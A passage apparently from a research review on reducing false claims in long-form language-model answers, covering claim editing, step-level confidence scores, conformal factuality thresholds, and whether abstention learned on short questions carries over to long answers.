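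On this scale, making claims less specific worked better than removing them for all five models. It lowered the average area under the risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of information kept, from 0.47 to 0.39 for biographies and from 0.26 to 0.22 for LongFact. The researchers also tried telling the models to match the level of detail to their confidence as they wrote. At the same coverage, this gave an average risk 12 points higher than the separate editing step on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact. The editing method still misses false claims that the model states with high confidence, and its extra steps add computing time.

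Removing a claim works less well when later claims depend on it, as in a mathematical proof. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that replacing one step with an IDK token can make the solution incoherent. Their system keeps the whole solution and highlights the low-confidence steps.

They trained Qwen3 4B to state a confidence for each step, but only had labels for final answers, so they combined the step confidences into one number, either by multiplying them or by taking the minimum. Multiplying allows every step to be overconfident. For example, ten steps at 80% each give an overall confidence of 11%, which may be about right for a wrong solution even though 80% is too high for its faulty steps. Taking the minimum is stricter, because an overall confidence of 11% then requires at least one step to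 be at 11%.

On 100 hard mathematics problems, a randomly chosen correct step had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 62% of the time before training. After training, this rose to 74% with multiplication and 79% with the minimum. GPT-5 judged which steps were correct, so these figures depend on its accuracy.

### Removing claims with a statistical guarantee

A developer may want to promise that, say, 90% of answers contain no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced a method for this in 2024, called conformal factuality. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) and *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describe how it works:

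1. Collect answers to a set of calibration questions, split them into claims and give each claim a confidence score.
2. Check the claims, and note the score of the most confident false claim in each answer.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. With n answers and an allowed failure rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In new answers, remove every claim that does not score above the threshold.

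With 99 calibration answers and a failure rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If a new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its most confident false claim is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold, in which case the system removes every false claim.

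The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the system then has to remove more true claims. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains nothing false. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the failure rate could be much higher for obscure subjects than for familiar ones. Longer answers generally need a stricter threshold, because one false claim counts as a failure and 50 fairly reliable claims often include at least one error.

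Goren and colleagues avoid this last problem by setting a target for the share of claims that are wrong, rather than requiring every claim to be right. They chose the threshold using 30% of the prompts in each benchmark. Over 500 runs per benchmark, the average share of wrong claims on the remaining prompts was close to the target, though individual runs varied.

Filtering claims one by one can also remove a premise and leave its conclusion. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a version of the method that uses a graph of the dependencies between claims, but notes that the true dependencies may not be available in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead applies the threshold to whole candidate answers as the model generates them. It reports that this produces more useful answers than filtering afterwards, especially when claims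 depend heavily on each other.

### Whether abstention carries over from short questions

Few researchers have directly tested whether abstention learned on short answers transfers to long ones. The closest test is by Wang and colleagues (2025), who trained two models to refuse short questions they could not answer and then asked them for biographies. Qwen3 4B refused about 30% of the requests, and MiMo 7B about 20%.

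The researchers describe this as caution learned on short questions carrying over to long answers. But they had also trained the models on long answers, with a reward that depended on every claim being supported. The models could have learned to refuse or say less from that training alone. The results for Qwen, with the training variant that had the model summarise its reasoning, fit either explanation:

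| Biographies by Qwen3 4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that were right | 28.7% | 75.7% |
| Claims per answer | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| Answers without a false claim | 5.0% | 44.2% |

The last row counts a refusal as an answer without a false claim. If about 30% of the requests ended in refusal, only about 14% produced a biography without errors. This is still better than 5%, but the improvement is much smaller than it appears in the table.

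The learned refusals also depended on the prompt. In another experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. A user who asks for a biography is unlikely to include such an instruction, so a developer would have to put it in the system prompt.

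A model that judges short questions well may still misjudge the same facts in a longer answer. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also asked for each of their five facts separately. For 22% to 27% of the facts, a typical model was right in one format and wrong in the other, and it was usually right when the question was asked separately. Some of this difference is due to the automatic grader, which disagreed with a person on 5% to 8% of answers. Abstention labels based on short questions would therefore be wrong for many facts in longer answers.

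Evidence in the other direction is indirect too. Wu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 4B to output one confidence score for a whole mathematical solution, then tested it on the short factual questions in SimpleQA. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%, so part of the ability carried over from long reasoning to short facts. But the model remained overconfident. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it correctly chose whether to answer 54% of the time. Since it could correctly answer only 6% of the questions, always abstaining would have been right 94% of the time.

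A direct test would be to use only short questions to train a model to abstain, and then ask it for biographies. Researchers would check whether each biography left out the facts on which the model abstained when asked about them separately, and kept the facts it knew.
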